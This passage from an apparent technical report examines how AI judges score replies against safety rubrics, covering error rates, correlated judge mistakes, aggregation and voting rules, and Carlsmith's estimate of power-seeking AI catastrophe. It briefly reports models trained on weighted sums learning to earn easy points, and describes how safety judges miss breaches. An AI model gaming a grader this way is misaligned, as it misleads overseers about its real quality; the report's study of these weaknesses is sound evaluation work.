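In September 2026, Zhu published an audit that reports both error rates and shows which checklist lines produced the errors. The audit used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements. Zhu assembled each answer from a random selection of the statements, and so knew which ones it contained. Zhu replaced about two-thirds of the missing statements with similar but different sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked every statement as present or absent. In one answer about refrigerators, it marked a statement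 about an expansion valve as present, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

Haiku accepted 10.4 per cent of the absent statements and rejected 0.1 per cent of the present ones. If the statements were warnings that a safe reply must contain, these would be its false-pass and false-alarm rates on the sub-questions. If the errors were independent, the all-must-pass rule with ten warnings would flag 1 per cent of complete replies (1 − 0.999^10), compared with 40 per cent in the earlier example, where the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent. With 50 warnings, it would flag about 5 per cent.

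False alarms hardly compound with this judge, but a reply that lacks one of the ten warnings would still pass 10.3 per cent of the time. That is almost exactly the false-pass rate on one question, because the judge almost never wrongly rejects the reply on the other nine. The false-alarm rate is based on roughly one wrong rejection in the whole audit, so it could be somewhat higher. At 0.3 per cent, the upper end of Zhu's confidence interval, the judge would wrongly flag 3 per cent of complete replies.

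The errors were also concentrated on a few checklist lines, which the average doesn't show. Haiku made 85 errors on the 130 lines that could be scored. Five lines accounted for 25 of those errors, and 96 lines had none. Each line applied to about 14 answers, and the statement it checked for was typically missing from six of them. If that was also true of the five worst lines, Haiku failed to notice about five of every six missing statements on them. An answer whose only fault fell under one of those lines would then usually pass, even though the judge's average false-pass rate is 10.4 per cent. The developer could remove almost a third of the errors by rewriting those five lines.

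A safety filter also needs a rule for replies that the software can't read. Haiku's output lacked ten usable verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers, and Zhu left those answers out of the error rates. A cautious filter would block all 30, or one answer in seven, which is far more than it would flag through false alarms. However, nearly all of the unreadable outputs came from two questions.

Real safety criteria will probably produce more errors than this, because the answers repeated the checklist statements word for word and Haiku mostly had to check whether a sentence appeared. The balance of errors may also differ. In ShellBench's sample of safety criteria, the AI grader wrongly passed 3 of the 13 that human annotators failed and wrongly failed 7 of the 88 they passed. If that sample is representative, the grader's false-alarm rate is about 8 per cent per criterion, enough to flag more than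 half of safe items on a ten-question list.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Running the same judge several times shows whether its answers are repeatable. Repeatability is easier to measure than correctness because it needs no human labels. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 responses five times. It gave the same answer every time on 99.2 per cent of 510 criterion judgments. Its average kappa between runs was 0.98, but its kappa with humans, on the separate sample of 200 gradings, was 0.88. A majority vote over the five runs could change only about four of the 510 answers, so it would leave nearly all of this judge's errors in place.

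Voting helps more when a judge's answers vary. Peng and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy more on coding records than on research reports, with most of the gain in the first three to five votes. After that, most of the remaining errors were ones the judge made every time.

AI judges can mark essays consistently without marking them accurately. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges mark 977 Portuguese essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A single marking was dependable by the usual standard for nine of the judges. But one judge's marks averaged 30 points above the human reference, and another's averaged 189 points below. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best AI judge agreed less closely with a trained marker than a second trained marker did.

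Error rates can also go out of date. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average essay mark fell by 133 points. With a pass mark, more of the same essays would have failed. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the study, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays. Whenever the judge's model changes, a developer can run both versions on a fixed set of labelled replies and, if the answers have shifted, measure the error rates on each question again.

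### One criterion at a time or all together

The judge can answer the ten paracetamol questions in ten separate requests or in one. Separate requests cost more, and the evidence on whether they improve accuracy is mixed.

Peng and colleagues found that asking several questions at once affected accuracy more when the material was longer. On research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, in either direction. On the much longer coding records, every model they tested became less accurate once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

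In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging a whole rubric together with asking about each criterion separately on shorter texts, using three AI judges and nine sets of material. The methods were at parity in 16 of the 27 comparisons, meaning the difference was reliably within five percentage points, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. Judging the whole rubric together was clearly better in two comparisons, both on learners' essays, and clearly worse in two others. Only the gains on essays, of about six points each, remained significant after correcting for the 27 comparisons. All six comparisons on yes/no criteria were at parity. Asking separately took 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, partly because the judges wrote something about every criterion either way.

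The two methods can make different mistakes even when their accuracy is similar. The judges changed 12 to 24 per cent of their answers when they switched methods, compared with 7 to 14 per cent when they repeated the whole-rubric request on a smaller sample. So the developer has to measure error rates with the method she will use.

Asking for a rationale may affect whether to use separate requests. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 AI judges, found that separate requests lowered macro F1 by an average of 3.0 points when the judges also had to give a rationale, but by only 0.2 points when they didn't. With separate requests, asking for a rationale lowered the score on the safety criterion by 1.7 points and on truthfulness by 4.6. Developers who ask for a rationale with each separate answer, as the *Autorubric* software does, should check whether it reduces accuracy.

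The main argument for separate requests is that they should reduce halo, the tendency of one impression, such as a courteous tone, to influence all of a judge's answers. Sunkavalli looked for halo in essay marks for five skills by removing the effects of essay quality and judge severity, then measuring how strongly the remaining errors correlated. When six cheaper judges marked each skill in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges.

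People show halo too. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that AI judges might show more of it than trained markers, but it used different essays and skills for the two groups. On the same essays and skills, no AI judge showed more halo than the worse of two human markers. Sunkavalli leaves open whether AI judges show more halo than people, because the result depends heavily on how the errors are calculated.

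Reducing halo can improve some verdicts and worsen others. Under the all-must-pass rule, less correlated false alarms block more safe replies, but a judge that misses one breach is also less likely to miss a second in the same reply. For a long agent record, the accuracy results still favour separate requests. For a short chatbot reply, the developer should try both separate requests and a single combined one on her labelled set, and compare the final verdicts as well as the answers to each sub-question.

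### When judges make the same mistakes

Having several models answer the question about dosage is a good way to reduce false passes only if the models miss different doses. In May 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had already labelled each pair.

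The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with the formula

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. If the correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

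The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, against 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Many of these pairs are ambiguous, and the "correct" answer is only the one most humans chose, so the judges may share a defensible reading of some of them. But two further sets of 1,000 items gave similar results, with 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

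Judges also share errors on rubric criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a fast model that gives probabilities without writing any reasoning, and examined the errors it was most confident about on criteria with graded levels. In those cases, the study's three ordinary AI judges gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent. Peng and colleagues found less overlap among three of the strongest judges, whose errors coincided 16 per cent of the time on research reports. This is still more than the roughly 4 per cent expected by chance for judges that are each wrong about 8 per cent of the time.

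These correlations compare different judges on the same question. A developer can use them to decide whether a second model is worth adding for the question about dosage. She can't use 0.39 in a calculation for one model answering ten different questions, because models may make the same mistakes about doses without this affecting how any one of them judges privacy.

Zhu's audit provides a little evidence about one judge answering many questions. The average correlation between Haiku's errors on different checklist lines was 0.063, far lower than the correlation between nine judges' errors on one question. Haiku's errors still clustered in some answers more than they would if they were independent, and differences in difficulty between lines explained only about half of this clustering. However, checking whether a sentence appears leaves little room for a halo effect, where a judge's overall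 impression influences its individual answers. Errors may be more strongly correlated when a judge weighs the tone and safety of a reply.

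## Combining the answers into one verdict

Suppose the judge answers "safe" to nine of the ten paracetamol questions and "unsafe" to one. Whether the reply should go out depends on which question was answered "unsafe" and how likely that answer is to be wrong. The table applies six rules to two such replies. The first is safe, but the judge wrongly marks it as shaming the user. The second recommends an excessive dose, and the judge correctly marks it unsafe on that question.

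| Rule | Safe reply, false alarm on tone | Excessive dose, noticed |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Fails | Fails |
| Equal points, pass mark 80% | Scores 90%, passes | Scores 90%, passes |
| Worst score | Fails if the tone score is low enough | Fails |
| Four decisive criteria plus a sum | Passes | Fails |
| Weights fitted to examples | Depends on the weight for tone | Depends on the weight for dose |
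| A judge makes the final decision | Judge may overlook the false alarm | Judge may excuse the dose |

Under the worst-score rule, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the reply passes if its lowest score reaches the pass mark. With yes/no answers, this is the same as the all-must-pass rule. Under the fourth rule, the answers to the questions about dose, alcohol, a shared ingredient and self-harm must all be "safe", and so must the answers to at least four of the other six.

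The two replies score the same when every criterion has equal weight. Giving the dose more weight separates them. If the dose is worth five points and each other criterion one, the reply with the excessive dose scores 9 out of 14, or 64 per cent, and fails against a pass mark of 80 per cent. But a reply that approves of a beer with the tablets still passes with 93 per cent. With that pass mark, a criterion can fail a reply by itself only if it carries more than a fifth of the total weight, and at most four criteria can carry that much.

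The next table uses the error rates from the earlier example (5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent false passes on each question, with independent errors). Each unsafe reply in the table contains only the breach named for it.

| Rule | Safe replies flagged | Excessive dose passed | Approval of alcohol passed | Private information passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass | 40% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
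| Equal points, pass mark 80% | 1.2% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Dose worth five points, pass mark 80% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Four decisive criteria plus a sum | 19% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 80% |

Using decisive criteria produces half as many false alarms as the all-must-pass rule and misses only slightly more of the dangerous doses. However, it also misses more privacy leaks, as the last column shows. Anyone who thinks that leaking a user's medical history is as bad as a wrong dose has to make privacy decisive too, and accept more false alarms.

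A sum does more damage when developers train a model on it, because the model can learn which points are easy to earn. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers edited a model's medical answers before any training. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points, while naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the sum by 7.3. Changing the weights didn't help. The trained model scored 25.3 on the physicians' criteria with the new weights and 26.0 with the old ones. Grouping the criteria did help, and partial credit for a group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit.

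### Weights fitted to examples

A developer can have experts rank some responses and then calculate the weights that best reproduce the ranking, instead of choosing weights by hand. OpenAI did something like this in 2024 in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, starting from a language model's probabilities that short propositions about each response were true. The researchers also multiplied these probabilities to estimate how likely the response was to be "ideal", "less good" or "unacceptable". They then added a weighted sum of all these probabilities to a separate helpfulness score.

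They fitted the weights to responses written for the purpose, so they already knew how the responses should be ranked. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a set might contain one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The chatbot trained with this method scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback about safety. A chatbot trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so most of the advantage over human feedback came from avoiding needless refusals. The method also needed a capable grader, as average accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for the largest.

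Deliberately written examples can include faults that ordinary examples may lack. If none of the ranked replies recommends a dangerous dose, the calculation cannot work out a weight for dose. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had this problem with a rubric of 329 items, many of which described behaviour that rarely or never occurred in its experiments. In that study the same model also scored the items and ranked the responses, so the weights reproduced the model's own priorities. Fitting also tends to give a low weight to a question that the judge often gets wrong, however serious the fault it covers, because the judge's answers to it predict the ranking poorly.

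### Leaving the decision to a judge

A judge can also decide how much each criterion counts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with two kinds of reward. In the first, a judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up fixed weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, the judge read the response with the whole list of criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

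The judge's single rating produced the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums give the developer more control but "can be brittle". With their weights, meeting one important and one optional criterion exactly makes up for missing an essential one. Removing the importance labels had little effect on the HealthBench score (38.8 without them, 37.2 with them), so the labels probably don't explain why the judge's rating did better.

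*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the same conclusion. With the wording of the criteria unchanged, a model trained on a single rating of the whole list scored 36.7 on the physicians' criteria, nearly 11 points above the model trained on the sum. But in both experiments the judge rated the response without first writing down an answer to each criterion. A judge given ten finished answers and asked for a verdict may behave differently, especially if some are wrong.

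A judge's scores on separate attributes may not show how it reached its verdict, even when they predict that verdict well. In *What makes the whole?* (ICML 2026), Bhat and Varma asked four models to give summaries, dialogues and essays an overall score and scores on individual attributes. A weighted sum of the attribute scores accounted for 76 to 93 per cent of the variation in the overall scores. However, the implied weights put the attributes in an order almost unrelated to the order people gave them. The rank correlation was between −0.07 and 0.20, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation.

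Bhat and Varma also made texts worse in one chosen respect. They found that even when an overall score could be rebuilt from its sub-scores, it did not always respond to the damage as the sub-scores implied. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in this behaviour as the choice of model did. So a developer who lets a judge decide the verdict can't rely on its separate scores to show that dosage affects that verdict, but she can test this by planting an excessive dose in an otherwise excellent reply and seeing whether the verdict changes.

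### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria should count only if another is met. Telling the user how long to wait before her next dose is useful if the dose is right, but a plain sum of the scores gives the same credit when the dose is dangerous. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* found that withdrawing all such credit did worse than a plain sum, and it proposes a softer rule called GEAR.

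Before seeing any responses, a model marks which criteria depend on which. The judge then estimates the probability p that a response meets a criterion. If that criterion depends on one other, GEAR replaces p with

p × [Q + (1 − Q)λ],

where Q is the probability that the response meets the other criterion, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. By default λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 where the first criterion doesn't apply at all unless the other holds.

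Suppose the judge gives the waiting time 0.9 and the safety of the dose 0.1. The credit for the waiting time is then 0.9 under a plain sum, 0 under the strict rule, and 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25, under GEAR with a strong dependency. If the dose was actually safe but the judge was unsure and gave it 0.4, GEAR gives 0.47, about half the credit under a plain sum, while the strict rule still gives 0.

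Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tasks.

| Model trained | Plain sum | Strict rule | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The gain depends on using the correct dependencies. On HealthBench, GEAR scored 62.9 with the correct dependencies and 55.8 with randomly rearranged ones, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum. In 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65 per cent of the credit that responses deserved, while the strict rule kept 23 per cent.

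A simpler fix is to write the condition into the criterion itself (for example, "states a waiting time and recommends a safe dose") and go back to a plain sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3. A developer with ten questions could start with this fix.

GEAR reduces penalties as well as credit, which can be dangerous in a safety check. For example, a criterion that penalises a reply for giving a dose without a waiting time applies only if the reply gives a dose. If the judge misses the dose because it is written as "the same again" instead of a number, the penalty disappears and an unsafe reply may pass.

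In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a model turns the written rubric into a fixed diagram of steps before it sees any response. Some steps average scores, while others apply a cap or a veto, such as limiting the final score if the judge raises a safety flag. Software then carries out the steps in order, so the cap applies however good the rest of the response is.

To isolate the effect, the experiment combined the same answers to the criteria in two ways, with the diagram and with a weighted sum. On four sets of responses scored from 1 to 5, the diagram matched the reference score exactly more often than the sum did, by 5.79, 3.26, 2.60 and 0.36 percentage points. On two of the four sets, though, the sum more often came within one point of the reference. The improvement is real but modest, and some of it may come from rounding, because the diagram also rounded its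 results differently and the experiment doesn't separate that from the caps and vetoes. The stronger reason to use fixed steps in a safety check is that a developer can read the veto and confirm that it works.

### Discounting uncertain answers

A yes/no answer doesn't show how sure the judge was. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, measure this by asking about each criterion in six wordings with the same meaning. The judge is probably sure if all six answers agree and probably unsure if they split four to two.

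The next step is to turn the split into a weight. Pan and colleagues had about 2,000 criterion judgments with known correct answers, and for each they calculated the distance between the correct answer (0 or 1) and the share of wordings that produced a "yes". For a new answer, they measure the distance from the majority answer instead, and the weight is roughly the share of known cases with a distance at least that large. A unanimous answer has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1. A four-to-two answer has a distance of one third, and if only 10 per cent of the known cases had a distance at least that large, its weight is about 0.1. This technique is called conformal calibration, and it doesn't require retraining the judge.

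Pan and colleagues used the weights to pick the better of two responses in five benchmarks, with three recent models as judges. Accuracy was 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points higher than with equal weights across all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark. Some of the gain came from taking the majority answer over six wordings. The largest gain was with DeepSeek V4 Pro on RewardBench 2, where equal weights scored 62.5 per cent with one wording and 68.2 per cent with the majority, while the new weights scored 75.9 per cent. Ignoring uncertain answers completely gave 69.3 per cent.

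Weighting answers by certainty can backfire in a safety verdict, because the weights ignore how much each criterion matters. Suppose the judge is certain about nine "safe" answers, but only four of the six wordings of the dose question produce "unsafe". If the dose answer gets a weight of 0.1 and the others get 1, the reply scores 9 out of 9.1, or 99 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under equal weights. When the judge is unsure about a dangerous dose, it makes more sense to check the answer again than to reduce the penalty.

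The method's mathematical guarantee covers only correct answers. If the known cases resemble the new ones, the chance that an answer is correct and also gets a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10 per cent. A wrong answer gets full weight if the judge makes the same mistake in all six wordings.

### Scoring a chain of steps

When the item is a piece of reasoning, each step can be a sub-question ("is this step correct?"). Developers train process reward models to score steps, mostly in mathematics, and use the scores to choose the best of many attempted solutions. If each score is the probability that a step is correct and errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct.

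The product falls with every step, even when all the steps are good. Fifty steps at 0.99 give 0.99^50, or about 0.61. Ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60, so a short solution with shakier steps scores about the same as a long one with better steps. Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises has the same effect. The minimum avoids this by taking only the weakest step, which gives 0.99 for the long solution and 0.95 for the short one. But the minimum is the same whether a solution has one step at 0.95 or ten.

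The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, also removes the effect of length, but it can hide a fatal error. If one of the fifty steps scores 0.1 and the rest score 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.95, while the minimum is 0.1 and the product is about 0.06.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested the length effect in practice. Each maths problem had 32 attempted solutions, and Zheng replaced one of them with a copy of another with one step removed. Removing a step takes a number below 1 out of the product, so the product goes up if the other scores stay the same. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two problem sets, the replacement changed the chosen solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap between the product and the minimum was 10.1 points. A rule that favours arguments with missing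 steps is a poor choice for checking safety, because the missing step may be the one that fails.

The choice of rule seems to matter much less for getting the right final answer. With a Qwen scoring model, the product and the geometric mean each chose a correct answer on 447 of 500 easier problems. On 500 harder ones, the product chose correctly on 372 and the geometric mean on 369. Other comparisons disagree about which rule is best. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules, while *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found a slight advantage for the ordinary average. The 2025 paper still adopted the minimum, on the principle that one error invalidates a proof.

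In current practice, the way scores are combined depends partly on what they mean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained to classify steps as right or wrong. For models whose scores can be any real number, it takes the minimum, because those scores aren't probabilities. All these tests compare solutions to the same problem, which tend to have similar lengths. A developer who applies the same pass mark to short and long chains has more reason to avoid the product.

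### Voting on the questions or on the verdict

With several judges, the developer also has to decide when to count votes. Suppose three judges check a reply on two criteria, the dose and whether a second medicine has the same ingredient, and the reply must pass both.

| | Dose | Shared ingredient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Judge B | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Judge C | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
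| Majority | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

A majority of the judges pass the reply on each question, yet two of the three think it is unsafe. The reply goes out if the developer counts votes on each question and then applies the all-must-pass rule, but not if she counts the judges' overall verdicts.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, asked whether a group finds the truth more often by voting on each question or by voting directly on the verdict. They assumed, as Condorcet's jury theorem does, that judges are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. They proved that voting on each question is always better if the group has to reach the right verdict for the right reasons, with a correct majority on every question. If only the verdict matters, Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that voting on each question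 is still usually more reliable, but that voting on the verdict is more reliable in some cases.

Voting on each criterion passes every reply that voting on the overall verdict passes, because whenever two of three judges think a reply passes both criteria, each criterion has at least two "safe" votes. It also passes some replies that voting on the verdict would fail, like the one in the table. For a safety check, this means that voting on each criterion can only produce more false passes and fewer false alarms.

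If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each criterion, voting on each question wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe replies and passes 9.3 per cent of replies with one breach. Voting on the verdict flags 30 per cent of safe replies and passes 6.9 per cent of those with one breach. With these figures, voting on the verdict is right more often overall only if more than 80 per cent of replies are unsafe. If 2 per cent are unsafe, it blocks about 200 extra safe replies for every extra unsafe one it stops. That is many false alarms, though they may be justified if the item being judged is an action that an agent can't undo.

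Getting the reasons right also matters in practice, because the developer needs to know what to fix. If she takes a vote on the verdict in the table, she learns that something is wrong with the reply, but no particular fault has a majority. Such cases are easy to detect automatically, so she could have a pharmacist review just those.

### When the judge can't tell

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a question. If the user never mentioned her health, the judge can't know whether the packet's limit is right for her, so it can only guess if it must choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and offer four ways to treat that answer: skip the criterion, give it zero, give it partial credit, or count it as a fail.

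Suppose the judge answers "safe" to nine of ten questions but can't tell whether the dose is safe. If each question is worth one point, skipping the dose question leaves nine points out of nine, or 100 per cent. Half credit gives 95 per cent and no credit gives 90, so the reply passes an 80 per cent mark in every case. Under the all-must-pass rule, skipping the question has the same effect as answering "safe". Rao and Callison-Burch skipped such criteria by default in their tests, which is reasonable when marking chemistry answers, but in a safety check it lets a reply pass when evidence is missing. Scoring the criterion as zero can do the same if it is a penalty, because zero then means that no penalty applies.

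The other rules each need their own way to handle "cannot tell". The worst-score rule needs a number for it, and if that number is 0.5, it will usually be the lowest score and decide the verdict. In a product of step scores, a 0.5 halves the result. Fitted weights can treat "cannot tell" as a third answer with its own weight, but only if it occurs often enough in the examples. A judge who makes the final decision may read "cannot tell" as a warning or ignore it, so the developer has to test which happens. If one of three voting judges abstains, the other two may split between "safe" and "unsafe", and the developer has to decide beforehand whether a split should block the reply.

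Abstaining also makes a method's accuracy look better than it is. Chen, Mu and colleagues compared ways to choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, a checklist method called TICK was right on 84 per cent of the pairs it decided, against 81 per cent for their own method. But TICK gave no usable decision on 36 per cent of the pairs, mostly because of ties. When undecided pairs are counted as errors, TICK's accuracy falls to 54 per cent, while their method's stays at 81 per cent.

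Referring every "cannot tell" to a person is the cautious choice, but that person's workload grows with the number of questions. If the judge can't tell on 3 per cent of replies for each question, independently, a person would have to read 26 per cent of all replies to cover ten questions. Referring only the "cannot tell" answers on the four decisive questions reduces that to 11 per cent.

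## Multiplying probabilities in a safety argument

A judge who can't settle a sub-question can still estimate how likely each answer is. Large safety decisions, such as whether to release a new AI model, concern events that haven't happened yet, so they depend heavily on such estimates.

If a conclusion needs every one of its premises to be true, its probability is a product. For three premises,

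P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, so it assumes the earlier premises are true. Six premises at 0.8 each multiply to 0.26, and six at 0.9 multiply to 0.53. Underestimating every premise by ten percentage points can therefore roughly halve the result, even though each estimate looks reasonable. The same arithmetic penalised long chains of reasoning steps, but developers can check those scores against known correct answers, which nobody has for most premises about future AI.

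### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains a well-known estimate of this kind. Carlsmith estimates how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or hacking, make plans, and understand what they could do with more power.

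| Premise, assuming those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
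| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the result to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 per cent. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got results from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also found that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

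He first made the report public in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note putting his overall probability above 10 per cent. That is twice the original figure, but raising the probability of each of the first five premises by eight percentage points would produce it. His estimate for the first premise is also out of date, and anyone who now considers that premise certain and keeps the other five numbers gets 7.9 per cent.

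### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that chains like this one bias the answer downward. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the statistician Nate Silver for this. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance. Trump won the nomination, but one surprise is weak evidence against a 2 per cent forecast, since such events should happen occasionally. The example does show how easily a chain produces a small number, because six stages multiply to 2 per cent even if each has a probability of about 52 per cent.

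Yudkowsky alleges three faults, and they need different remedies. The most basic is multiplying unconditional probabilities. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that a forecaster considering a later stage must assume that every earlier stage succeeded. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the race as it looked in 2015, rather than as it would look after Trump had kept winning.

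This fault can cause a large error. If six premises each have an unconditional probability of 0.8, the probability that all six are true can be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on how they are related. The product, 0.26, is right if they are independent. Premises in one argument often share causes and so tend to be true together, in which case the product is too low. One premise can also make another less likely. A trillion dollars of damage from AI would make Carlsmith's fifth premise more likely by showing that earlier precautions had failed, but less likely by frightening governments into acting. Carlsmith states his probabilities as conditional but still lists this fault as a risk, because it is hard to imagine how one's beliefs would change in a world one has never seen.

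Kaufman multiplied probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky criticised him for it. Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional on the earlier stages. If so, he avoided this fault and was right to multiply them.

A forecaster can also be reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses prediction markets, where people bet on events, to show how high the right probabilities can be. In late March 2016 the markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That corresponds to something like 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for getting through the convention once he had them. Either number might have sounded overconfident by itself. A forecaster who never gives any premise more than 90 per cent will give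 a conclusion with ten premises at most 35 per cent, however strong the evidence is. The limit falls to 12 per cent with twenty premises and 0.5 per cent with fifty.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. The agreement is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the versions consistent. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias. On the sixth premise, though, reluctance to approach certainty can't have lowered the total much, because raising that premise from 95 to 100 per cent would only take the total from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent.

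The remaining fault is leaving out other routes to the same conclusion, since the product gives the probability of only one route. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He calls his result a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

His general reply is that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some conclusions do need many things to be true, and an argument with few premises can hide that. There is also old evidence that direct estimates err in the other direction. In a 1974 passage that Farnam Street quotes, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people overestimate the chance of several events all happening because they start from the probability of a single stage and adjust too little. For six independent stages at 90 per cent each,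 someone might estimate 75 per cent, when the correct figure is 53. Multiplying corrects that mistake, but it doesn't correct stage estimates that are too low.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the list contains. If every item must go wrong for disaster to happen, a writer who sets each probability a little too low makes disaster look too unlikely. If each item is a separate way disaster could happen, the estimate can come out too high. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one, so a writer who is reluctant to go below 5 per cent can make almost anything look dangerous by listing enough routes.

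### When an estimate built from parts is less noisy

Besides these biases, every estimate contains random error. A person who is asked the same question a month later may well give a different number. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out how the random error in a probability built from parts depends on those parts, and compared it with the error in a direct estimate.

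The simplest case uses one related event. Suppose a pharmacist wants the probability that the paracetamol reply is safe, and this depends on whether the user is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. Call the probability that she is taking one q. Call the probability that the reply is safe a if she is, and b if she isn't. The overall probability is then

qa + (1 − q)b.

This is a weighted average, so independent errors in a and b partly cancel. If all three numbers are as noisy as a direct estimate and their errors are small and independent, the variance of the result is roughly the variance of a direct estimate multiplied by

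q² + (1 − q)² + (a − b)².

Building the estimate from parts reduces random error when this factor is below 1, that is, when (a − b)² is less than 2q(1 − q). With q at 0.3, a at 0.6 and b at 0.95, the factor is 0.70, and the typical error falls by 16 per cent. If the cold remedy made the reply almost certainly unsafe, so that a was 0.1, the factor would be 1.30 and the typical error would rise by 14 per cent, because any error in q would then have a large effect on the estimate.

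The method works best when the parts are no harder to estimate than the whole, their errors are independent, the related event is uncertain, and the answer doesn't depend too strongly on that event. If the judge is consistently too optimistic about all three numbers, the errors won't cancel out.

An experiment supports this kind of splitting. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, had business students estimate probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by conditioning on a related event. The conditioned estimates were more accurate and changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. But the students were averaging over a related event, whereas a chain of required premises multiplies probabilities. If six premises at 0.9 each have an independent typical error of 0.05, their product has a typical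 error of about 0.07, which is larger than that of a direct estimate with a typical error of 0.05. The experiment therefore supports conditioning on a well-chosen event, but not using long chains of premises.

### Adding up the doubts in a safety case

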